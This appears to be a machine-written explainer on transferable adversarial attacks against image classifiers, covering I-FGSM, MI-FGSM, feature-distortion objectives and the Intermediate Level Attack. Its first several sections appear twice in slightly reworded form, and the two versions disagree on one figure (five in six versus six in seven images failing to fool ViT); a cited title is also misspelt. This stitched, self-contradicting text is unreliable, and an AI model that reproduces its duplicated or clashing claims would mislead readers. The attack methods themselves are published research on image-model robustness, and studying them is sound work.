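# Feature-level adversarial attacks that transfer between image classifiers

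## Adversarial transfer and hidden layers

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person notices little or no change. An image built to fool one neural network often fools a second network whose parameters the attacker has never seen, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is a security problem because operators of real systems rarely publish their models, but an attacker can build images against a public model instead. It also bears on how similar the computations of separately trained networks are. Most attacks use a network's output scores, but feature-level attacks use the activations in one or more hidden layers to try to make the images transfer more often.

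### Classifier, attacker and budget

A digital image is an array of numbers from 0 to 255, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. An image classifier passes this array through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new array from the one below it. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a hidden layer outputs a set of grids called feature maps. Each grid holds the responses of one learned pattern detector at different positions in the image. Low layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and higher layers to something closer to the parts of objects. Each number in a feature map is an activation, computed by a hidden unit. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, takes in a 224 by 224 pixel image as 150,528 numbers, and the third of its four main stages outputs 1,024 grids of 14 by 14, or 200,704 activations.

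The top layer reduces all this to one score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph dataset used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes.

A transfer attack uses one network, the surrogate, to craft an image meant to fool another, the victim. The attacker has full access to the surrogate's architecture, parameters, activations, and gradients. Some attacks on closed models send the victim many trial images and learn from the scores or labels it returns, but a transfer attack submits only the finished image.

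An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it predicts the wrong class the attacker chose in advance. The difference is large on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class the network rated least likely, to cause mistakes such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

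The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change any pixel value, so $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the altered one. The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale (16/255 in papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1), so a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. They also cite an earlier finding that classifiers misclassify adversarial images much more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

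### I-FGSM and MI-FGSM

Two attacks serve as baselines throughout this literature, and both start from the loss that classifiers are trained to minimize. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to $y$. The loss is small when $p_y$ is close to 1. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixel values, which shows whether to raise or lower each one to increase the loss. Both attacks keep the network's parameters fixed and use this gradient to change the image so that the loss increases.

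The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this once. It moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. I-FGSM, the iterative form that Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \big)$$

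Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of its starting value and within the range 0 to 255. A typical setting is ten steps of 1.6, which add up to a budget of ε = 16. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a huge gradient. For a targeted attack, the loss uses the chosen class instead of the true one, and the attacker subtracts the step to make the chosen class more probable.

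MI-FGSM adds momentum, a standard trick from network training. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{q_t}{\sum_i |q_{t,i}|}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the pixel gradient of the loss at step $t$, and the total starts at $g_0 = 0$. Dividing by the sum of absolute values puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. The usual choice is $\mu = 1$, which is roughly where Dong and colleagues found transfer to peak and which makes the total a plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

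Suppose a pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice and then down, for a net change of one step up. MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ accumulates the gradients to 3, then 5, then 4, all positive, so it moves the pixel up three times. MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and the targeted attack tracks of a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, and later papers, including most of those on feature-level attacks, use its update rule.

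### Overfitting to the surrogate

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks more than a hundred attacks under common settings, and the baselines transfer badly. Their success rates below are percentages for untargeted examples built on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through attention.

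| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate on all but a handful of the 1,000 images, and ViT on about one in thirteen. The ViT figure may be slightly too high, because the success rate counts every adversarial image that the victim misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that all their networks classified correctly. Momentum roughly doubles the success rate on Inception-v3 and ViT, but five in six images still fail to fool ViT.

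FGSM, which takes a single step, fools the surrogate ResNet-50 only half the time, yet its images transfer better than those of I-FGSM to each of the seven victims in the benchmark that have no special defence. I-FGSM's nine extra steps therefore make the attack far stronger on the surrogate but weaker on these seven victims. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. As they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, success on the other networks gradually fell, while for MI-FGSM it stayed high.

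They called this overfitting, by analogy with training a model. The image corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to an unseen victim to performance on unseen test data. On this view, more surrogates should help just as more training data does, and they do. Against Inception-v3, I-FGSM examples made on each of three other networks succeeded 26.7% to 37.8% of the time. When Dong and colleagues attacked the averaged logits of the same three networks, the rate was 72.1%, and 87.9% with momentum. The comparison without momentum seems to me the best evidence for the overfitting account, because the update rule and the budget stay fixed and only the number of surrogates changes.

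## Adversarial transfer and hidden layers

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while a person notices little or no change. An image built to fool one neural network often fools another whose parameters the attacker has never seen, which is called transfer. Transfer is a security problem because operators of real systems rarely publish their models, and it lets an attacker develop the images on a public model instead. It is also relevant to how similar the computations of separately trained networks are. Most attacks use the network's output scores to decide how to alter an image, but feature-level attacks use the activations in one or more hidden layers, with the aim of producing images that transfer more often.

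### Classifier, attacker and budget

A digital image is an array of numbers from 0 to 255, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. An image classifier passes this array through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new array from the one below it. In a convolutional network, a hidden layer outputs a set of grids called feature maps, each holding the responses of one learned pattern detector at different positions in the image. Lower layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and higher layers to something closer to the parts of objects. Each number in a feature map is an activation, computed by a hidden unit. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, and the third of its four main stages outputs 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14, or 200,704 activations.

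The top layer reduces all this to one score per class, called the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes.

In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to one network, the surrogate, including its architecture, parameters, activations and gradients, and uses it to make an image meant to fool another network, the victim. Some other attacks on closed models send the victim many trial images and learn from the scores or labels it returns, but a transfer attacker finishes the image on the surrogate before submitting anything to the victim.

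An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. The difference is large on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore also targeted the class the network rated least likely, to get mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

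The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the altered one. The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale (16/255 in papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1), so a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. The same paper cites an earlier finding that classifiers misclassify adversarial images much more often than noisy ones, even when the noise changes the image much more.

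### I-FGSM and MI-FGSM

Two attacks serve as baselines throughout this literature, and both start from the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the loss is $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss is small when this probability is high. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $J$ with respect to every pixel value, which shows the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacks keep the network's parameters fixed and adjust the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

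The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this once. It moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. I-FGSM, the iterative form that Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \big)$$

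Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of its starting value and between 0 and 255. A typical setting is ten steps of 1.6, which together can move a pixel by the full budget of ε = 16. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a small gradient moves as far in each step as one with a large gradient. In a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the chosen class instead of the true one, and the attacker subtracts the step to make the chosen class more probable.

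MI-FGSM adds momentum, a standard trick from network training. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{q_t}{\sum_i |q_{t,i}|}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the pixel gradient of the loss at step $t$, and the total starts at $g_0 = 0$. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ the total is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. The usual choice is $\mu = 1$, and Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked around that value.

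Suppose a pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, up and down, a net change of one step. MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ accumulates 3, then 5, then 4, all positive, so the pixel moves up three times. MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and the targeted attack tracks of a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, and many later attacks keep its update rule and change only the objective.

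### Overfitting to the surrogate

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark showing that the baselines transfer badly. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, for untargeted examples built on a ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 16. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through learned weights.

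| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate on all but a handful of the 1,000 images, and ViT on about one in thirteen. The ViT figure may be slightly too high, because the benchmark's success rate counts every adversarial image that the victim gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that all their networks classified correctly. Momentum roughly doubles the success rate on Inception-v3 and on ViT, but about six in seven images still fail to fool ViT.

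FGSM takes a single step and fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, only half the time, yet its images transfer better than those of I-FGSM to all seven undefended victims in the benchmark. I-FGSM's nine extra steps make the attack far stronger on the surrogate but weaker on those victims. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. As they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, success on the other networks gradually fell, while for MI-FGSM it stayed high.

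They called this overfitting, by analogy with training a model. The image corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to an unseen victim to performance on unseen test data. If the analogy is right, more surrogates should help as more training data does, and they do. I-FGSM examples built on each of three other networks alone fooled Inception-v3 26.7% to 37.8% of the time. When Dong and colleagues attacked the averaged logits of all three, the rate rose to 72.1%, and adding momentum raised it to 87.9%. The first increase is probably the best evidence for the overfitting account, because the update rule and the budget stayed fixed and only the number of surrogates changed.

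The explanation for why momentum helps transfer is more tentative. Attacks transfer because different networks draw similar boundaries between classes near an image, but each network also has small pockets of error that the others lack. Dong and colleagues suggest that greedily increasing the surrogate's loss easily leads into such a pocket, while a steadier direction is more likely to avoid it. They did find that successive MI-FGSM perturbations point in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM. But a steadier direction also makes the whole perturbation larger, as with the pixel above that ended three steps from its start instead of one, and they acknowledge that the extra size may itself help transfer. Their experiments do not separate the two effects.

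### A hidden layer as the place to aim

Overfitting describes the pattern but doesn't identify which part of the surrogate the image depends on. That part may be the top of the network, where the surrogate combines its features into class scores in its own particular way. An attack on a hidden layer can avoid relying on the quirks of that combination, which an attack on the logits or the loss exploits.

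Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, gave a further reason based on perturbation size. Larger perturbations generally fool networks better, whether size is measured in the pixels or in a hidden layer. In the pixels, a larger perturbation is also more visible, and the attack's budget limits both. Size in a hidden layer is less closely tied to visibility. Two altered images can both stay within 16 of the original at every pixel yet produce changes of very different size at the layer, so the attacker can look for one that produces a large change there without making the alteration more visible.

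To state this exactly, write $F_l(x)$ for the output of layer $l$ when the input is $x$, with all its activations strung out into one long vector. The feature discrepancy is the change that the perturbation causes at that layer:

$$d = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$$

For the third stage of ResNet-50, $d$ has 200,704 entries, some positive and some negative. A feature-level attack replaces the loss $J$ with an objective that depends on $d$, or on the altered activations themselves. It can still backpropagate from the objective to the pixels, take the sign of the gradient, step, clip, and repeat. These attacks differ mainly in which changes to the layer's activations their objectives reward.

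Attacking a hidden layer may not improve transfer, because the layer belongs to the surrogate just as much as the logits do. Huang and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial examples as overfitted to the surrogate's feature representation as well as to its architecture. Targeting a hidden layer can help only if the victim computes something similar and the attack disturbs the part that the two networks share. The results so far are mixed enough to take this concern seriously. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, some feature-level attacks transfer far better than MI-FGSM and others transfer worse.

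A toy layer makes the choice concrete. Suppose a hidden layer of the surrogate has three units, with activations $h = (4, 4, 1)$ on the clean image, and that the logit of the true class is

$$z = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - h_3 = 4 + 2 - 1 = 5$$

Units 1 and 2 support the true class, unit 1 twice as strongly per unit of activation, and unit 3 counts against it. The attacker has found two altered images, both within the pixel budget:

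| | Feature discrepancy $d$ | New activations | True-class logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 1) | 5 |
| Candidate A | (−2, 0, +1) | (2, 4, 2) | 2 |
| Candidate B | (0, −4, 0) | (4, 0, 1) | 3 |

Candidate A weakens the strongest evidence for the true class and strengthens the evidence against it. Candidate B reduces unit 2 to zero and leaves the other units unchanged. If the logits of the other classes don't change, an output-level attack favours A because it lowers the true-class logit by 3, while B lowers it by 2.

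Now suppose the victim has the same three units but combines them differently, as $0.5\,h_1 + h_2 - 0.5\,h_3$. Its clean logit is 5.5. Candidate A lowers this to 4 and candidate B lowers it to 1.5, so B, which looked weaker on the surrogate, is the much stronger attack on the victim. With other weights, A could just as well have remained stronger. The attacker cannot see the victim's weights and has to choose between A and B using only the surrogate.

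## Pushing hidden activations away from their clean values

An attacker who cannot see the victim's weights might look for the altered image that most changes a hidden layer's activations. Several attacks from 2018 and 2019 do roughly this. Earlier work had found that small pixel changes can shift hidden activations by a large amount.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, pulled the activations towards a chosen point instead of pushing them away from their clean values. They picked a second image $x_g$, the guide, from a different class, and altered the first image until its hidden representation resembled the guide's:

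$$\min_{x'} \; \| F_l(x') - F_l(x_g) \|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < 10$$

This objective doesn't use class labels. They tested it on 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, altering one image in each pair to match the activations of the other, the guide, in the layer just below the logits of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. CaffeNet gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none their original label.

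Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. The damage to the original representation transferred better than the resemblance to the guide, which is a reason to drop the guide and maximize the damage directly.

The attack also worked on copies of CaffeNet with random weights. In the layer just below the logits, it cut the distance between the attacked image's activations and the guide image's to 12% of its starting value in the trained network, 12% with random orthonormal weights, and 26% with ordinary random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing about images, so a large change in a layer's activations doesn't show that the attack has found features another network would share.

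### Distance from the clean activations

Without a guide, the simplest objective is the length of the feature discrepancy $d$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \| F_l(x') - F_l(x) \|_2 = \max_{x'} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}$$

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, called this quantity neural representation distortion. They maximised it at a single middle layer of VGG-16, conv3.3, with signed gradient steps like those of I-FGSM. The attack needs no label. At the clean image, $d$ is zero and the distance is at its minimum, so there is no gradient to follow. They therefore added random noise to the image before the first step.

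Their argument for the objective starts from I-FGSM's overfitting. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they measured the distortion that I-FGSM and MI-FGSM cause as the number of steps grew. I-FGSM's distortion fell, and so did its transfer to Inception-v4, a later network of the same family. MI-FGSM's distortion stayed high. The measurement doesn't show that distortion causes transfer, because the larger pixel changes from momentum could explain both the distortion and the transfer.

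Earlier in 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, had used the same distance as one of three terms:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\| T(F_l(x')) - T(F_l(x)) \big\|_2 + \eta \sum_i \big| R_i(x' - x) \big|$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, with the surrogate's prediction as $y$. The second sums the distance over many layers, and over all of them in most surrogates. $T$ takes the square root of each activation's absolute value and keeps its sign, so that a few very large activations don't dominate the sum. Zhou and colleagues added the second term because the gradient of the loss can become extremely small as it propagates back through a deep network, while a hidden layer close to the pixels gives a stronger gradient.

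The third term rewards smoothness. $R_i$ is the average of the perturbation over a 3 by 3 block of pixels. This average is close to zero if neighbouring pixels alternate between +16 and −16, and 16 if they all change by +16. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that convolutions average away fine-grained noise, so a perturbation made of smooth patches should survive more layers.

The benefit depended heavily on the surrogate. Inception-v4 classified 97.6% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy on examples built on Inception-v3 fell to 67.7% under I-FGSM, 47.3% under MI-FGSM and 22.1% under the three-term attack. When the examples were built on VGG-16, I-FGSM did slightly better than the three-term attack, leaving 24.5% accuracy rather than 28.1%. Zhou and colleagues note that VGG-16 has fewer layers and that its gradients are several orders of magnitude larger. If so, it hardly has the problem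 that the distance term is meant to solve.

They also tested the added terms separately on Inception-v3. The distance term accounted for most of the gain against ordinary networks, while the smoothness term helped mainly against adversarially trained ones, whose training data included adversarial examples. These tests did not isolate the distance term, because the cross-entropy loss stayed in the objective and kept pushing the image away from its class. Naseer and colleagues removed that loss, so their work better isolates the effect of distance.

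### Choosing which activations to raise and lower

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack in *FDA*. They argued that output-level attacks change the label but leave the hidden activations largely intact. To check this, they used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activations match a given set. When they inverted the activations of an image altered by PGD, an iterative attack much like I-FGSM, they recovered an image remarkably similar to the clean one.

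They also measured the cosine distance between clean and altered activations just below the logits, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. On ResNet-152, the distance was 0.49 for PGD against the predicted class and 0.81 for their attack. On Inception-v3 the gap was small, with 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for their attack.

The loss tries to lower the activations that support the current prediction and raise the others. Finding out which ones support it is hard, so Ganeshan and colleagues use a rule of thumb. At each position in the feature maps they take the mean $m$ of the clean activations across all channels, and they count a unit as supporting if its clean activation $a_i$ is above that mean. With $a'_i$ for the altered activation, the attack increases

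$$\log \big\| \{ a'_i : a_i < m \} \big\|_2 \; - \; \log \big\| \{ a'_i : a_i > m \} \big\|_2$$

summed over every nonlinearity in the network. Unlike a distance, this expression distinguishes between raising a unit and lowering it. They acknowledge that not all high activations support the prediction but found the approximation usable. The paper concentrates on damage to the attacked network and to tasks built on its features, such as image captioning, more than on transfer between classifiers.

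Dispersion reduction needs even less information. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, minimised the standard deviation of one feature map:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{Std}\big( F_l(x') \big)$$

The formula uses neither a label nor the clean activations. Lu and colleagues compare the attack to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it disappear. A completely flat feature map would give the later layers no information, whatever their task.

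They also give an argument for why the true-class logit should fall. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, $z = \sum_i w_i a_i$. A small step that lowers the standard deviation moves each activation towards the mean, in proportion to its distance from it. The logit then changes by

$$\Delta z \; \propto \; - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

where the covariance treats the weights and activations as paired samples. If units with high weights also tend to have high activations, the covariance is positive and the logit drops. Lu and colleagues infer this alignment from the fact that the network classified the clean image correctly. The inference is plausible but not airtight, since a logit can also be large because the weights and activations are both high on average, and flattening the activations does not touch that part. The argument is also cleanest for the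 layer directly below the logits, whereas the attack worked best on the middle layers of VGG-16.

Most of the evidence for dispersion reduction comes from tasks other than classification. With a budget of 16, Lu and colleagues report that victim models scored 52% lower on object detection and 31% lower on segmentation, which labels every pixel, than they did under the best output-level attack compared. On these tasks, they saw no overfitting for any of the attacks as they raised the number of steps from 20 to 500. An objective without labels has an advantage when the victim doesn't predict the surrogate's classes, but that advantage may not carry over to attacks between two ImageNet classifiers.

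### Size without direction

The example of the three-unit layer with clean activations (4, 4, 1) shows what distance leaves out. Candidate A changed the activations by (−2, 0, +1) and candidate B by (0, −4, 0). Suppose a new candidate, C, raises unit 1 from 4 to 9 and leaves the other two unchanged. To apply the Feature Disruptive Attack, we can treat the units as three channels at one position, with a clean mean of 3.

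| | True-class logit | Distance (attack raises it) | Feature Disruptive Attack (attack raises it) | Standard deviation (attack lowers it) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | 5 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| Candidate A | 2 | 2.24 | −0.80 | 1.15 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 4 | −1.39 | 2.08 |
| Candidate C | 10 | 5 | −2.29 | 4.04 |

Candidate B has a larger distance than A, although A lowers the logit more. That alone isn't a serious flaw, because B was the better attack on the imagined victim that weighted the units differently. Candidate C is a bigger problem because it has the largest distance of all, yet it makes the surrogate more confident in the correct answer. It would also raise that victim's logit from 5.5 to 8. Squaring the entries of $d$ discards their signs, so the objective treats added evidence the same as removed evidence.

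The other two objectives both pick A and reject C, but only because the units with high activation in this example happen to support the true class. Suppose the clean activation of unit 3, which counts against the true class, were 5 instead of 1. The mean would be 4.33, above the activations of units 1 and 2. The Feature Disruptive Attack would then reward raising units 1 and 2 and lowering unit 3, all of which increase the true-class logit.

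A real layer has hundreds of thousands of units, and the pixel budget rules out most combinations of changes to them. A large disturbance to the layer usually destroys some of the evidence for the true class, which is probably why pushing activations far from their clean values works as often as it does. By contrast, random changes to the pixels have very little effect. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise with a budget of 16, the accuracy of Inception-v4 fell only from 97.6% to 94.6%.

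### Results against plain momentum

In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran representation distortion and the Feature Disruptive Attack alongside MI-FGSM on four surrogates. The table gives some of the attacks' success rates in per cent. Inception-ResNet-v2 is a convolutional network that combines the Inception and ResNet designs.

| Surrogate → victim | MI-FGSM | Representation distortion | Feature Disruptive Attack |
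| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 → Inception-v3 | 80.3 | 73.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 84.4 | 73.0 | 78.7 |
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 42.4 |
| Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-152 → Inception-v3 | 57.2 | 64.5 | 60.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 → Inception-v4 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 67.8 |

Each of the four surrogates had six victims, for 24 pairs. Representation distortion beat MI-FGSM on 16 of them and the Feature Disruptive Attack on 11. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, both did worse than MI-FGSM on all six victims.

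The VGG-16 result is hard to square with the reasoning of Naseer and colleagues, who wrote that they chose VGG because Inception and ResNet networks did not offer enough distortion within the budget. In the 2021 comparison, distortion beat MI-FGSM mostly when the examples were built on the networks they had avoided. VGG-16 was still the better surrogate in absolute terms, since distortion examples built on it fooled Inception-v4 72.8% of the time, against 60.3% for those built on Inception-v3. But MI-FGSM gained even more from using VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues had also seen no benefit from VGG-16, so the pattern is probably not specific to one set of experiments.

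The attacks also differ in how often they fool the surrogate itself. With full access to Inception-v3, MI-FGSM fooled it on every image, representation distortion on 90.2% and the Feature Disruptive Attack on 81.3%. A failure under these conditions means that the attack disturbed the layer without removing enough support for the true class. Candidate C shows an exaggerated form of this failure.

Wang and colleagues blame the limited transfer of distance-based attacks on what they call indiscriminate distortion. A classifier uses any signal that raises its accuracy, including faint patterns that other networks don't pick up, and a distance counts changes to those patterns as much as changes to the object in the picture. Wang and colleagues consider the channel mean too crude to filter out these patterns. Their own attack weights each activation by its estimated importance, and they may have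 tuned the attacks they compared it with less carefully. Huang and colleagues measure the distance only along the direction in which an existing adversarial example has moved the layer's activations.

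## Intermediate Level Attack: amplifying a baseline perturbation in one layer

In the Intermediate Level Attack, the attacker first runs an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM on the surrogate and records how the resulting adversarial example changes the activations of one hidden layer. The attacker then searches for a new image that changes them in roughly the same direction but by more. Huang and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning the first example, although the search restarts from the clean image and keeps only the direction of the activation change.

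### Trading direction for size

Examples from an ordinary attack transfer much better than random noise, so the direction in which they push the surrogate must be at least partly right for other networks, though it probably isn't the best one. Since larger perturbations tend to fool more networks, Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker should accept a somewhat worse direction in exchange for a larger perturbation. The direction can't be too much worse, because a change in an arbitrary direction, like random noise, does little damage.

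In pixel space, an attack that already uses its full budget can't make the perturbation larger by changing its direction. Suppose the attack moves all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by the full budget of 16. The perturbation's length is then 16 × √150,528, or about 6,200, regardless of which values go up or down, and no perturbation within the budget is longer.

A perturbation can grow in a hidden layer without growing in the pixels. For example, a hidden unit might subtract one pixel value from its neighbour. If the attacker raises both values by 16, the activation stays the same, but if the attacker raises one by 16 and lowers the other by 16, the activation changes by 32. Both perturbations have the same length in the pixels and respect the budget. The budget still limits the change in the layer indirectly, because the activations depend on the pixels, but I-FGSM is designed to increase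 the loss, not to bring the change in the layer close to that limit.

### The two runs

The attack needs a surrogate, a baseline attack and a choice of layer $l$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the baseline attack on the clean image $x$ to get an adversarial example $x'$.
2. Pass both images through the surrogate and take the difference at layer $l$, $v = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$. This vector is the guide direction, and it stays fixed from here on.
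3. Go back to the clean image and set $x'' = x$.
4. Compute the feature discrepancy $d = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$, backpropagate the inner product $v \cdot d$ to the pixels, move each pixel one step according to the sign of its gradient, and clip to the budget.
5. Repeat step 4, ten times in the main experiments, and submit the final $x''$ to the victim.

The second run therefore solves

$$\max_{x''} \; v \cdot d = \max_{x''} \sum_i v_i d_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x'' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

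Huang and colleagues write this as a loss to minimise, $L = -\,v \cdot d$, and call it the projection loss. Minimising it maximises the length of the projection of $d$ onto the guide, $v \cdot d / \|v\|$, because $\|v\|$ stays constant during the run.

The inner product contains the trade between size and direction, since

$$v \cdot d = \|v\| \, \|d\| \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the discrepancy and the guide. The baseline example $x'$ has a discrepancy of length $\|v\|$ and an angle of zero. If the second run finds an image whose discrepancy is twice as long but points 45 degrees away from the guide, the inner product is 2 × 0.71 = 1.41 times that of $x'$. At 60 degrees, doubling the length only breaks even.

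The second run doesn't use the class label, and it uses the layers above $l$ only through the guide, which they helped shape in the first run. Unlike a run that uses the distance objective, it needs no random noise to start, because the gradient of $v \cdot d$ with respect to $d$ is $v$ everywhere, including at $d = 0$.

### The general form

The projection loss is a special case of maximising the inner product of a fixed vector $v$ with the feature discrepancy $d$. The term $v \cdot F_l(x)$ doesn't depend on $x''$, so maximising $v \cdot d$ is the same as maximising $v \cdot F_l(x'')$, a weighted sum of the layer's activations. In effect, the attacker replaces everything above layer $l$ in the surrogate with a single linear unit with weights $v$.

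The weights $v$ can also come from sources other than a baseline attack. If $v$ is the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the layer's activations at the clean image, then $v \cdot d$ is a first-order estimate of how much the perturbation raises the loss. If $v$ is the negative of a set of importance weights, maximising $v \cdot d$ lowers the activations that matter most to the true class. Many later feature-level attacks also maximise $v \cdot d$, but with different choices of $v$.

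The squared distance from the clean activations looks similar, because $\|d\|^2 = d \cdot d$, but it uses the discrepancy $d$ itself in place of the fixed guide $v$. The later steps therefore reinforce whatever direction the first few steps take, whereas a fixed $v$ lets the attacker choose the direction in advance.

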